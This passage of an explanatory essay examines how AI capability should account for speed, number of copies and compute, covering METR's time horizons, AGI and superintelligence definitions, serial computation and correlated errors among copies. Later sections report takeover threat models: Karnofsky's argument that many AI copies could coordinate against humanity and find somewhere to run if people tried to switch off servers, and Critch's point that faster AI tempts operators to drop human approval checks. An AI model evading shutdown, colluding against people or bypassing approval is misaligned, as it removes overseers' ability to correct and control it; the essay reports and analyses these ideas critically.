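Two later definitions also take efficiency into account. Ben Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" (2010) adapts Legg and Hutter's sum to particular goals and environments and divides by the computation used. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, but measures that efficiency relative to built-in knowledge and experience rather than computation, so a system that learned a new game from three examples by running a very large search could do very well on his measure.

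The three test cases come out very differently under the main four treatments:

| Treatment | Natural selection | Slow genius | Plodder with a vast computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Possibly high, if it counts as an agent | Near the top | As high as its answers deserve |
| Bits divided by resources | Very low | High per operation, low per year | Low |
| Production function | Large output from enormous inputs | Nothing for a century, then a great deal | Depends on the size of the computer |
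| Bounded optimality | A poor program for so vast a machine | Optimal, if no program could do better on such slow hardware | Far from optimal |

The slow genius is the difficult case, because dividing performance by operations gives the opposite verdict to dividing it by years. Under bounded optimality, the verdict depends on why the genius is slow, since a wasteful program counts against it but bad hardware does not.

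### Comparisons with people working for a stated time

Forecasters and AI companies rarely use any of these formulas. They usually compare an AI system with a number of people working for a stated time. They therefore specify the human labor precisely, but may give little detail about the AI system's speed, number of copies or runtime compute.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in images and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI would also have to handle exams, short articles and much white-collar work, and a one-month AGI would have to be able to found a startup or write a new operating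 system. He thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, since longer projects can almost always be split into parts.

A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

Ngo fixes the length of the task, the size of the group and the experts' skill, but explicitly sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggests that a principled approach would consider what fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs. He expects this rarely to matter, because he thinks an AI that can do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible fraction.

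One commenter thought that if GPT-4 couldn't answer a question in five minutes, it probably couldn't answer it in a thousand years either. The commenter added that an AI that kept getting smarter without limit the longer it ran would be quite unlike the language models of the day. Ngo replied that he was comparing what AIs can do "in any amount of time" with what humans can do in a limited time.

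Today's language models do gain from running longer, as McFadyen and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rate for output, the five million tokens they allowed per question would cost $200. Ngo was right that this is a negligible share of the world's computing power, but which questions a model gets right still depends on the budget. Whether a system is a one-hour AGI can therefore depend on how much is spent on running it.

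### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agent's chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

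The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the 2025 paper.

These are hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't report the agents' exact times because, it says, they vary so much with the provider and the setup. Running the same model faster would not change its time horizon unless the time limit had been cutting runs short.

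Extra copies don't lengthen the time horizon either, at least not by sharing out many short tasks. Under METR's rules, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or AI instances could divide them up. A true multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

METR launches six independent runs on each task and measures how often a run succeeds, rather than whether any run does. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could run six instances and recognise a correct result would therefore have completed about two-thirds of these tasks, compared with roughly half for a single run. The model's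 horizon would be longer if METR counted the best of six runs.

The definition doesn't specify a token budget. Each run has a token limit and a time limit, and METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. METR's note on model ability quotes the 2025 paper's rule that limits should be high enough "to reach a plateau in success rate". The rule is meant to measure the level at which performance stops improving, so that the result doesn't depend on the particular budget. The note also acknowledges that if the score never levels off, there is no plateau to report.

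The human times used to calculate METR's time horizons are less certain than they look, which makes the horizons less reliable than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with allowance for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured ten hours might really be four or 23.

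Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects earlier models more than recent ones.

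METR has since proposed a measure that includes the AI's costs, which The Decoder describes as an "expenditure horizon". This is the budget, including the cost of experiments, at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, while the human achieves more on larger ones. If the AI's price fell, its expenditure horizon would rise without any change to its weights, but its time horizon would stay the same.

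### Copies and speed inside the definition

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, used a much more specific milestone, the *superhuman coder*. A company with such an AI system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that thinks no faster than a person but makes far fewer mistakes could qualify.

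For a company with 1,000 research engineers, that means 30,000 agents. If nothing slowed them down and they didn't duplicate one another's work, they would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of the best engineer. Including these numbers made sense because the goal was to forecast how much AI would accelerate AI research, and a brilliant AI coder would accelerate it very little if a company could afford to run only one copy.

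The drawback of this precision is that the milestone depends on the company as much as on the model. Suppose the 30,000 agents need 10% of the company's chips. The AI is then not a superhuman coder, but it could become one without any change to its weights. The company could double its stock of chips, or it could dismiss half of its engineers, because 15,000 agents would then be enough.

The same group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a later, more loosely defined milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. They expect it some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Copies and speed still count, since they would influence the company's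 preference, but the description gives no figure for either.

### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* uses AGI to mean a system about as intelligent as a single median human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed what large groups of human experts can do across virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

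The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without some such restriction, humans could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Bostrom's indirect reach credits present-day humanity with so much because it allows this route. The report rules it out by fixing the humans' tools as well as their numbers and time.

DeepMind's group of 20,000 experts would do 200,000 person-years of work over a decade. Ngo's eight billion people would do eight billion person-years in one year, 40,000 times as much, so his standard for superintelligence requires far more total labour. However, DeepMind's group has ten times as long, which matters for research in which each step depends on the one before.

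For the AI, the report sets a time limit and little else. It states that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Suppose a developer had an AI that worked at the level of a good expert but ten times as fast. About 20,000 instances, if they coordinated as well as the imagined humans, would match the ten-year group in one year. With somewhat more instances, the developer might meet the report's standard without building a model more intelligent than an expert. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that running more instances of the same system wouldn't make an individual model more intelligent, but could be enough to run large organisations of digital workers that are collectively much more intelligent than the model.

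The definition also sets no limit on cost. A collective that met the bar only by using $1 billion of computing would already be an ASI, though hardly anyone could afford to run it. The report conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same work would cost about $250,000 six years later.

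## Faster thinking

DeepMind's standard for superintelligence includes a time limit, so a developer can get closer to meeting it by running the same weights on faster chips. A *pure speed-up* is a change that lets a system carry out the same computation in less clock time. The model writes the same tokens, including any mistakes.

Suppose a task takes *n* tokens of thinking, each depending on the ones before, and *e* seconds of waiting for something outside the model, such as a test program or a colleague's reply. At *r* tokens a second, the model meets a deadline of *D* seconds if

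$$\frac{n}{r} + e \le D$$

Without a deadline, *r* doesn't matter, so a pure speed-up doesn't change which untimed tasks a system can do, though it can add to the tasks the system can do by a deadline. Suppose a job requires generating a million tokens, which takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens a second and 33 minutes at 500. If the job is due in two hours, only the faster instance can finish it, and only if the waiting takes less than about 87 minutes. If the waiting alone takes more than two hours, no increase in speed will let the system meet the deadline.

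Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speed matters only relative to something else. If an agent and its whole environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same and nobody inside could tell. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations for each hour of thinking. An agent that uses this time to think longer before acting has a bigger computing budget as well as more speed. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same outputs is more intelligent. He argues that speed and intelligence are different, but concedes that the boundary between them is hard to draw clearly.

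### Does every task have a deadline?

One argument for counting speed as capability is that nearly every real task has a deadline or a rival. A trader has to act before the price moves, and a mathematician with no due date may have a rival working on the same theorem. If so, a faster system can do more of what people want done.

The premise is mostly true, but a deadline matters only if the system would miss it without the extra speed. If a system needs 56 hours to write a report that is due in a month, running ten times faster adds nothing to what it can do. For other tasks, the deadline is part of the task. A system that needs a minute to recognise a pedestrian can't drive, however accurate it is.

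The value of speed in a competition depends on how fast the rival is. Suppose an attacker and a defender are searching the same program for the same flaw. If both double their speed, the one that would have found it first still does. If only the attacker buys faster chips, the defender may no longer find the flaw first, but it would be odd to say that the defender's capability had fallen.

The argument would also make money a capability, since nearly every real task costs money and a richer firm can do more of them, but few people would count a firm's bank balance among its engineers' abilities. The argument does show that a claim about a time-limited task is incomplete unless it states how fast the system runs.

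### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists have faced the same problem when testing people. As *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* explains, a *power test* gives everyone enough time and scores them on whether their answers are right. A *speed test* has so many easy items that most people can't finish, and it scores people on how many they complete. Most real tests are a mixture.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, quote a definition of ability that suits power tests. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success, given infinite time. METR's time horizon has nearly the same form, because it uses a 50% success rate and limits meant to be too generous to affect the result. On Thurstone's definition, a pure speed-up does not increase ability.

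There is also a long tradition of counting speed as part of intelligence. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* describes a theory that if two people answer the same items correctly, the faster one is more intelligent. But the paper adds that speed became a larger part of testing mainly when group tests arrived, such as the Army Alpha and Beta tests of the 1910s, arguably for efficiency rather than for theoretical reasons.

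Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue that a timed test measures ability only at a given speed. They plot the ability of three fictional people against the speed at which they have to work. The curves cross, so who ranks highest depends on the speed. The minds in the previous section likewise changed rank as their budgets grew.

However, a person in a hurry differs from a model on faster chips, because people can do little about how fast they think and so mostly save time by thinking less about each question. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) compared three levels of time pressure on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles designed to be taken without a time limit. Even when everyone had enough time to finish at a leisurely pace, they sped up from the first item, and by more than they needed to. Accuracy fell by about a third of a standard deviation, even after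 Gonthier allowed for the time spent on each item, so the pressure seems to have changed how people reasoned as well as how long they spent reasoning.

The closest equivalent for a language model is a lower effort setting, which reduces *n* rather than raising *r*. Gonthier also reports that more able people often take longer over hard problems. This is evidence that extra steps help, but it isn't evidence about how quickly a machine should take them.

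### Speed as a tenth of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats speed as part of general intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten components worth 10% each, including speed, knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and memory.

The speed component has ten parts worth 1% each, such as reading, writing, simple arithmetic, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. A system earns the 1% for each part if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and needless "thinking" before a simple answer counts against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 out of 10, for reading, writing and arithmetic, although their total scores were 27% and 57%.

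Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because they take their components from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on a century of test results to sort human cognitive abilities into broad groups, including speed. They test AI systems for the same abilities because they regard people as the only existing example of general intelligence.

This reason carries less weight for machines. People can't switch to faster brains, so a speed test measures something about the person, whereas an AI system's speed depends partly on its operator's hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-5's missing speed points to slow processing of images, sound and other media. If slowness is the only obstacle, faster chips could raise its total score from 57% to 64% without any change to its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors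 and actuators, and it isn't obvious why the quality of its processors should be treated differently.

The case is disputed even for people. Gonthier notes that mental speed correlates with reasoning ability but may not cause it, and that the theory includes several kinds of speed whose relationship is unclear.

A better defence of the component is that it sets a minimum speed. A system that matches an educated adult should be able to hold a conversation, which it couldn't do if it took an hour over each sentence. But a system a million times faster than a human would get the same 10 points as one that only matched human speed. The definition therefore gives no credit for the extra speed that makes Bostrom's speed superintelligence superior.

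### Work that copies can't share

The main reason to treat speed and number of copies separately is that copies can't always replace speed. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain why. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, so several people could share the work, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Extra solvers would therefore speed up a stack of easy puzzles but not one hard puzzle, even if both take the same total work.

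Computer scientists make this precise by asking how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size when processors are plentiful. One processor needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers. With half a million processors, each adds one pair, then half of them add the resulting pairs, and so on, giving the total after about 20 rounds, the base-2 logarithm of a million. A problem counts as *parallel* if the number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of its size, while the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. If the number of rounds grows as the square of the logarithm, inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens need a number of rounds proportional to only 256 to 400, according to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026).

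The limit on processors is essential, because with enough of them one could look up every answer in a table of all possible inputs. For a problem with just 300 yes-or-no inputs, that table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A problem is *inherently serial* if one processor can solve it in a reasonable number of steps but no reasonable number of processors can solve it in few rounds. Liu and colleagues' simplest example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to eight fixed rules. Nobody knows a general way to find the colour of a cell after a million steps without working through the long sequence of earlier rows. Extra processors can fill in each row faster, but each row still depends on the one before it.

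When Liu and colleagues wrote, no one had proved that inherently serial problems exist, though most experts believe they do. They hypothesize that many important problems in machine learning, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical questions, are inherently serial, so progress on them needs more serial computation. They acknowledge that the theory concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method might handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. Other problems, such as guessing a password, are hard because there are so many possibilities. Copies are ideal for these because each can search its own share.

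### Serial steps in a language model

A language model does many computations in parallel for each token, but it can do only a limited number one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by the longest chain of simple operations in which each needs the result of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds on the number of such steps needed per token: 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights, but its upper bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

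To do more steps in sequence, the model has to write tokens and read them back, as in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. With ten thousand tokens, the larger Gemma model can do up to about 117 million successive steps. Using a related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the depth available between readable steps has grown slowly in recent open-weight models. Long serial reasoning in these models therefore still requires writing many tokens in order, and how long it takes depends largely on tokens per second.

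*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that in three models, chain of thought helped with mathematics but made almost no difference on two sets of general-knowledge and science questions. The paper explains this by classing the mathematics as serial and the other questions as parallel. That fits the theory, but the classes describe how a problem grows with size, and a fixed list of exam questions doesn't grow. The other questions may simply depend more on remembering facts.

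Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a cleaner test in *Let Me Think!*. It uses two separate chains of points, with their links listed in random order. The solver gets the starting point of one chain and two possible end points, and has to say which end is connected to the start. Each step reveals the neighbours of one point. If the chains have length 100, a solver can always succeed in 99 steps, but one that takes 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. They also found that, on leading open reasoning models, majority voting among many attempts was ineffective when each attempt was too short.

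This is strong evidence against replacing one long attempt with many short, independent ones. It is weaker evidence against using copies in general, because copies that shared their results could solve this puzzle in parallel. They could join neighbouring pieces of the chain, doubling the length of each piece every round, and cover 100 links in seven rounds.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. *L1* (2025) found that majority voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning at the same token budget. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that attempts made one after another did worse than parallel attempts on maths and coding problems, mainly because the sequential attempts explored fewer different solutions. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), eight quick attempts at one set of programming problems came within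 0.2 percentage points of a single attempt with long reasoning, in less than half the time. Many everyday tasks evidently don't need a long unbroken sequence of steps, so copies are a reasonable substitute for speed on those tasks.

### How fast a model can run

Work that does need such a sequence can be finished sooner only by using a method with fewer steps or taking each step faster. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces the equivalent of a little over three tokens a second. OpenAI's standard service writes about 15 times as fast as that, and its Ultrafast mode, at 750 tokens a second, about 225 times as fast. But METR describes agents as only several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, presumably because models write much more than a person would say aloud and often have to wait for programs to run.

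On ordinary chips, the main limit on speed is the time it takes to read the weights from memory. Liu and colleagues recommend hardware such as Cerebras's wafer-scale chips, which have extremely high on-chip memory bandwidth. But even if memory were instant, the model would still have to compute each token in successive steps. If the larger Gemma model took all 11,662 steps at one per nanosecond, roughly the clock rate of current AI chips, a token would take about 12 microseconds. The model would then produce about 86,000 tokens a second, about 115 times Ultrafast's top speed.

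This is only a rough ceiling. The same computation might be possible in fewer steps, but real arithmetic often takes several clock cycles, and a larger model would probably need more steps. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each exchange of results between chips a few metres apart adds ten nanoseconds or more. Running everything faster also produces more heat in the same space.

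### Amdahl's law

A much faster model may still speed up a project only a little. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl observed that the part of a job one can't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If thinking takes a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

A biology project might take 50 weeks, with 40 spent on reading, planning and analysis and 10 on growing cells and running experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 40 weeks shrink to less than three days, but the 10 weeks remain. The project then takes 10.4 weeks, which is only 4.8 times faster. With infinitely fast thinking, it would be 5 times faster.

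| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

At Ultrafast's 14 times standard speed, a project that is 80% thinking already runs 3.9 times faster, which is most of the possible gain. Waiting for people has the same effect as waiting for cells, so the figures would be the same if the 10 weeks were spent on getting an ethics committee's approval and interviewing patients.

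The law assumes that the other work stays the same, but a fast thinker may be able to reduce it by putting more thought into each experiment, designing better ones and needing fewer. If it could halve the laboratory time, the project would take 5.4 weeks and run about 9 times faster than at the start. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information, however long they think about it. Testing whether a drug is still safe after a year also takes a year, however fast the researcher thinks.

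### The slow-motion comparison

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses speed to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, he recommends showing people a slow-motion video in which a crowd looks almost like a still photograph. He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people. In one calendar year, these systems would experience 10 million subjective years, and humans would seem as motionless to them as plants.

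This is a useful thought experiment about human oversight even at much lower speeds. Suppose an AI system thinks for an hour before each major action and then waits ten minutes for a person to approve it. Approval takes a seventh of the total time. If the system thinks 100 times faster, the hour shrinks to 36 seconds but approval still takes ten minutes, which is now 94% of the total. The check is as good as before, but the operator has far more to gain by removing it. One commenter on Critch's post similarly argued that systems that can bypass people will have a competitive advantage over those that have to wait for them.

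The 10 million figure is much less convincing. Critch gets it by comparing transistors with brain cells, and a commenter traced it to a chip running at a billion cycles a second and a neuron at about a hundred. But a language model needs thousands of successive steps for every token. Even at the rough ceiling of 86,000 tokens a second, it would write only about 25,000 times as fast as a person talks. The video is less exaggerated than the argument, since another commenter calculated from its frame rate that it was slowed about 26 times.

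Critch speaks of actions as well as decisions, and several commenters objected that physical actions wouldn't speed up in the same way. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that had to persuade people would have to wait for them to answer. Others replied that it could talk to thousands of people at once and check every sentence from several angles before saying it, and each person would still think it had answered immediately.

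Critch says he has tried the comparison on about 30 people, showing half of them the video, and that those who watched it spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This is informal evidence that the video gets people thinking, but it isn't evidence about how likely a disaster is. The comparison also gives no reason to expect a fast system to be cleverer or hostile, since people would look just as still to Vinge's sped-up dog.

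Oversight is still possible at high speed, because the person in charge can make the system wait. Genewein and colleagues list among the peculiarities of digital minds that computers can slow down, or stop for any length of time and then resume. In the approval example, keeping the ten-minute check would make the system take about 18 times as long over each action as it would without one.

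## Many copies working in parallel

An operator who doesn't need one very fast instance can use the same chips to run many slower ones. A company that has just trained a model can run a great many, because training takes so much hardware. If training took *C* operations and one instance uses *c* operations a second, the same amount of computation could keep instances running for a total of

$$\frac{C}{c}\ \text{seconds}$$

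Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based a well-known 2022 argument on this division. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The division gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel. If training had lasted three months, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once.

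Karnofsky's figures, adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, were assumptions about a machine that nobody had built. But language models also take much less compute to run than to train. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. The compute used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 60 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size. The real figure is lower, because chips do fewer operations per second when generating text than when training.

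Karnofsky argued that AI systems with only human-level skills could overpower humanity, because they could outnumber people and earn money to rent more hardware. He assumed for the sake of argument that the copies would coordinate against humans. He also argued that a large population of AIs would probably find somewhere safe to run if people tried to switch off the servers. The division supports only his estimate of how many copies there could be, not whether they would work together or how much they would gain from it.

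### How many copies can companies run now?

In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's hardware for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. From that figure and from ChatGPT's usage, it estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends heavily on the conversion:

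| Basis for comparison | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Tokens in a person's thoughts, at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for a working day's worth of METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Operations per second in a human brain | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The second method seems the most informative because it compares work done rather than words produced. But it is based on software tasks, and GPT-5 might need relatively more or fewer tokens for other work.

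A newer estimate counts running instances, so it needs no conversion to workers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all the world's Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, had run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, at the end of 2025, they could have produced 500 million output tokens a second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, or 20 billion for requests with 8,000. Each user would have received at least 35 tokens a second, so the chips could have produced at most 14 million simultaneous streams of text in the first case and 570 million in the second. An agent that keeps a long record of its work in its input therefore uses far more of the chips' capacity than a chatbot answering a short question.

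Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and no single company had all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the total. Company figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that OpenAI had about half of that share and used roughly half of its computing power to run models. If its chips were about as efficient as the Blackwell fleet, OpenAI could have run very roughly 2 million to 100 million streams.

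An instance writing 35 tokens a second without a break produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals the thoughts of about 12 people by the table's first method, and the work of between 0.4 and 4 people by the second.

Forecasts for 2027 combine many copies with high speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That speed is 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second, which OpenAI's Ultrafast mode already exceeds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of Karnofsky's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources that train a powerful AI to be able to run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more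 efficient software together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would let a company run ten billion instances for every one it can run today, though they warn that more advanced AIs might each need much more computation.

### When many copies do more than one

Extra copies can raise *throughput*, the number of tasks finished in a given time. A thousand copies can translate a thousand letters in the time one copy translates one, but each translation is no better. Copies can also *search*, by making separate attempts at one problem or exploring different possible answers. This makes success more likely if the attempts differ and someone can recognise a good result. Finally, copies can *divide labour*, with each doing part of one task, but someone has to fit the parts together.

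Division of labour is the hardest to arrange. In *Superintelligence 5*, another post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace points out that someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would probably find it only a little sooner. She also observes that organisations react more slowly than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can respond at once, but the company as a whole relies on procedures it worked out months or years earlier.

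Communication also gets harder as a group grows. If every member has to keep in touch with every other, a group of *n* needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, which is 28 for eight agents and 499,500 for a thousand. A hierarchy avoids most of these connections, but the agents at the top then have to understand and check what everyone else is doing.

### Shared mistakes

Copies can also check one another's judgement, but they are much less useful for this if they make the same mistakes. Suppose *N* judges each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates has variance

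$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
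|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between copies. If every copy has learned the same false fact, a million of them will repeat it. The correction applies to averages and, approximately, to votes. It doesn't apply to throughput, or to a search with a reliable verifier (a check that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones), where one success is enough. Shared mistakes still hurt a search, because all the copies may overlook the same solution.

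Even different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models, found that on one set of test questions, two models chose the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time on questions with four options. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Copies of one model presumably make errors that are at least as similar.

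When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on two-hour tasks, all six runs had the same result on about two-thirds of them. If each run had an even chance of success on the remaining tasks, the correlation between runs was roughly two-thirds. By the formula, any number of such runs would then be worth no more than about 1.5 independent ones. This correlation overstates the effect of the runs being copies, because some tasks are hard for everybody and unrelated people would also tend to fail on the same ones.

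An operator can make the copies less correlated by giving them different instructions, information or training. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He writes that today's AI instances are far less diverse than a human team of the same size. But he expects further training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because developers can alter an artificial network much more easily than a brain.

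Agents' errors can also become more correlated as they work together. If communication makes fairly independent errors nearly identical, the group becomes equivalent to fewer independent judges, even though communication also helps it divide the work.

### Duplicated research

Research shows why doubling the workforce may not double the output. Trammell points out that two factories can make the same product and have twice as much of it, whereas two teams that make the same discovery have little more than one. Economists often represent this by making the rate of discovery depend on the number of researchers *L* raised to a power λ:

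$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

Charles Jones used this form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). A thousand times as many researchers make discoveries 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, about 178 times as fast if it is 0.75, and about 32 times as fast if it is 0.5.

The exponent is hard to measure from history. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would leave total output unchanged and put λ near zero. He thought this happened because the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries are made first. The earliest graphene experiments were fairly simple,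 but a few years later a publishable one required stacking several extremely clean layers with precisely placed wires. He doubted that science would keep its present pace if the scientific community shrank to its size in the 1700s. That objection seems right, so a fall in output per scientist can't by itself measure how much scientists hinder one another.

Trammell objects to the power law for a different reason. For any λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. He therefore adds a ceiling:

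$$\text{effective research effort} = \min(L,\ P)$$

Here *P* is the amount of research effort that current tools and methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. If *P* is 10,000 researchers, another 990,000 add nothing until someone improves the tools.

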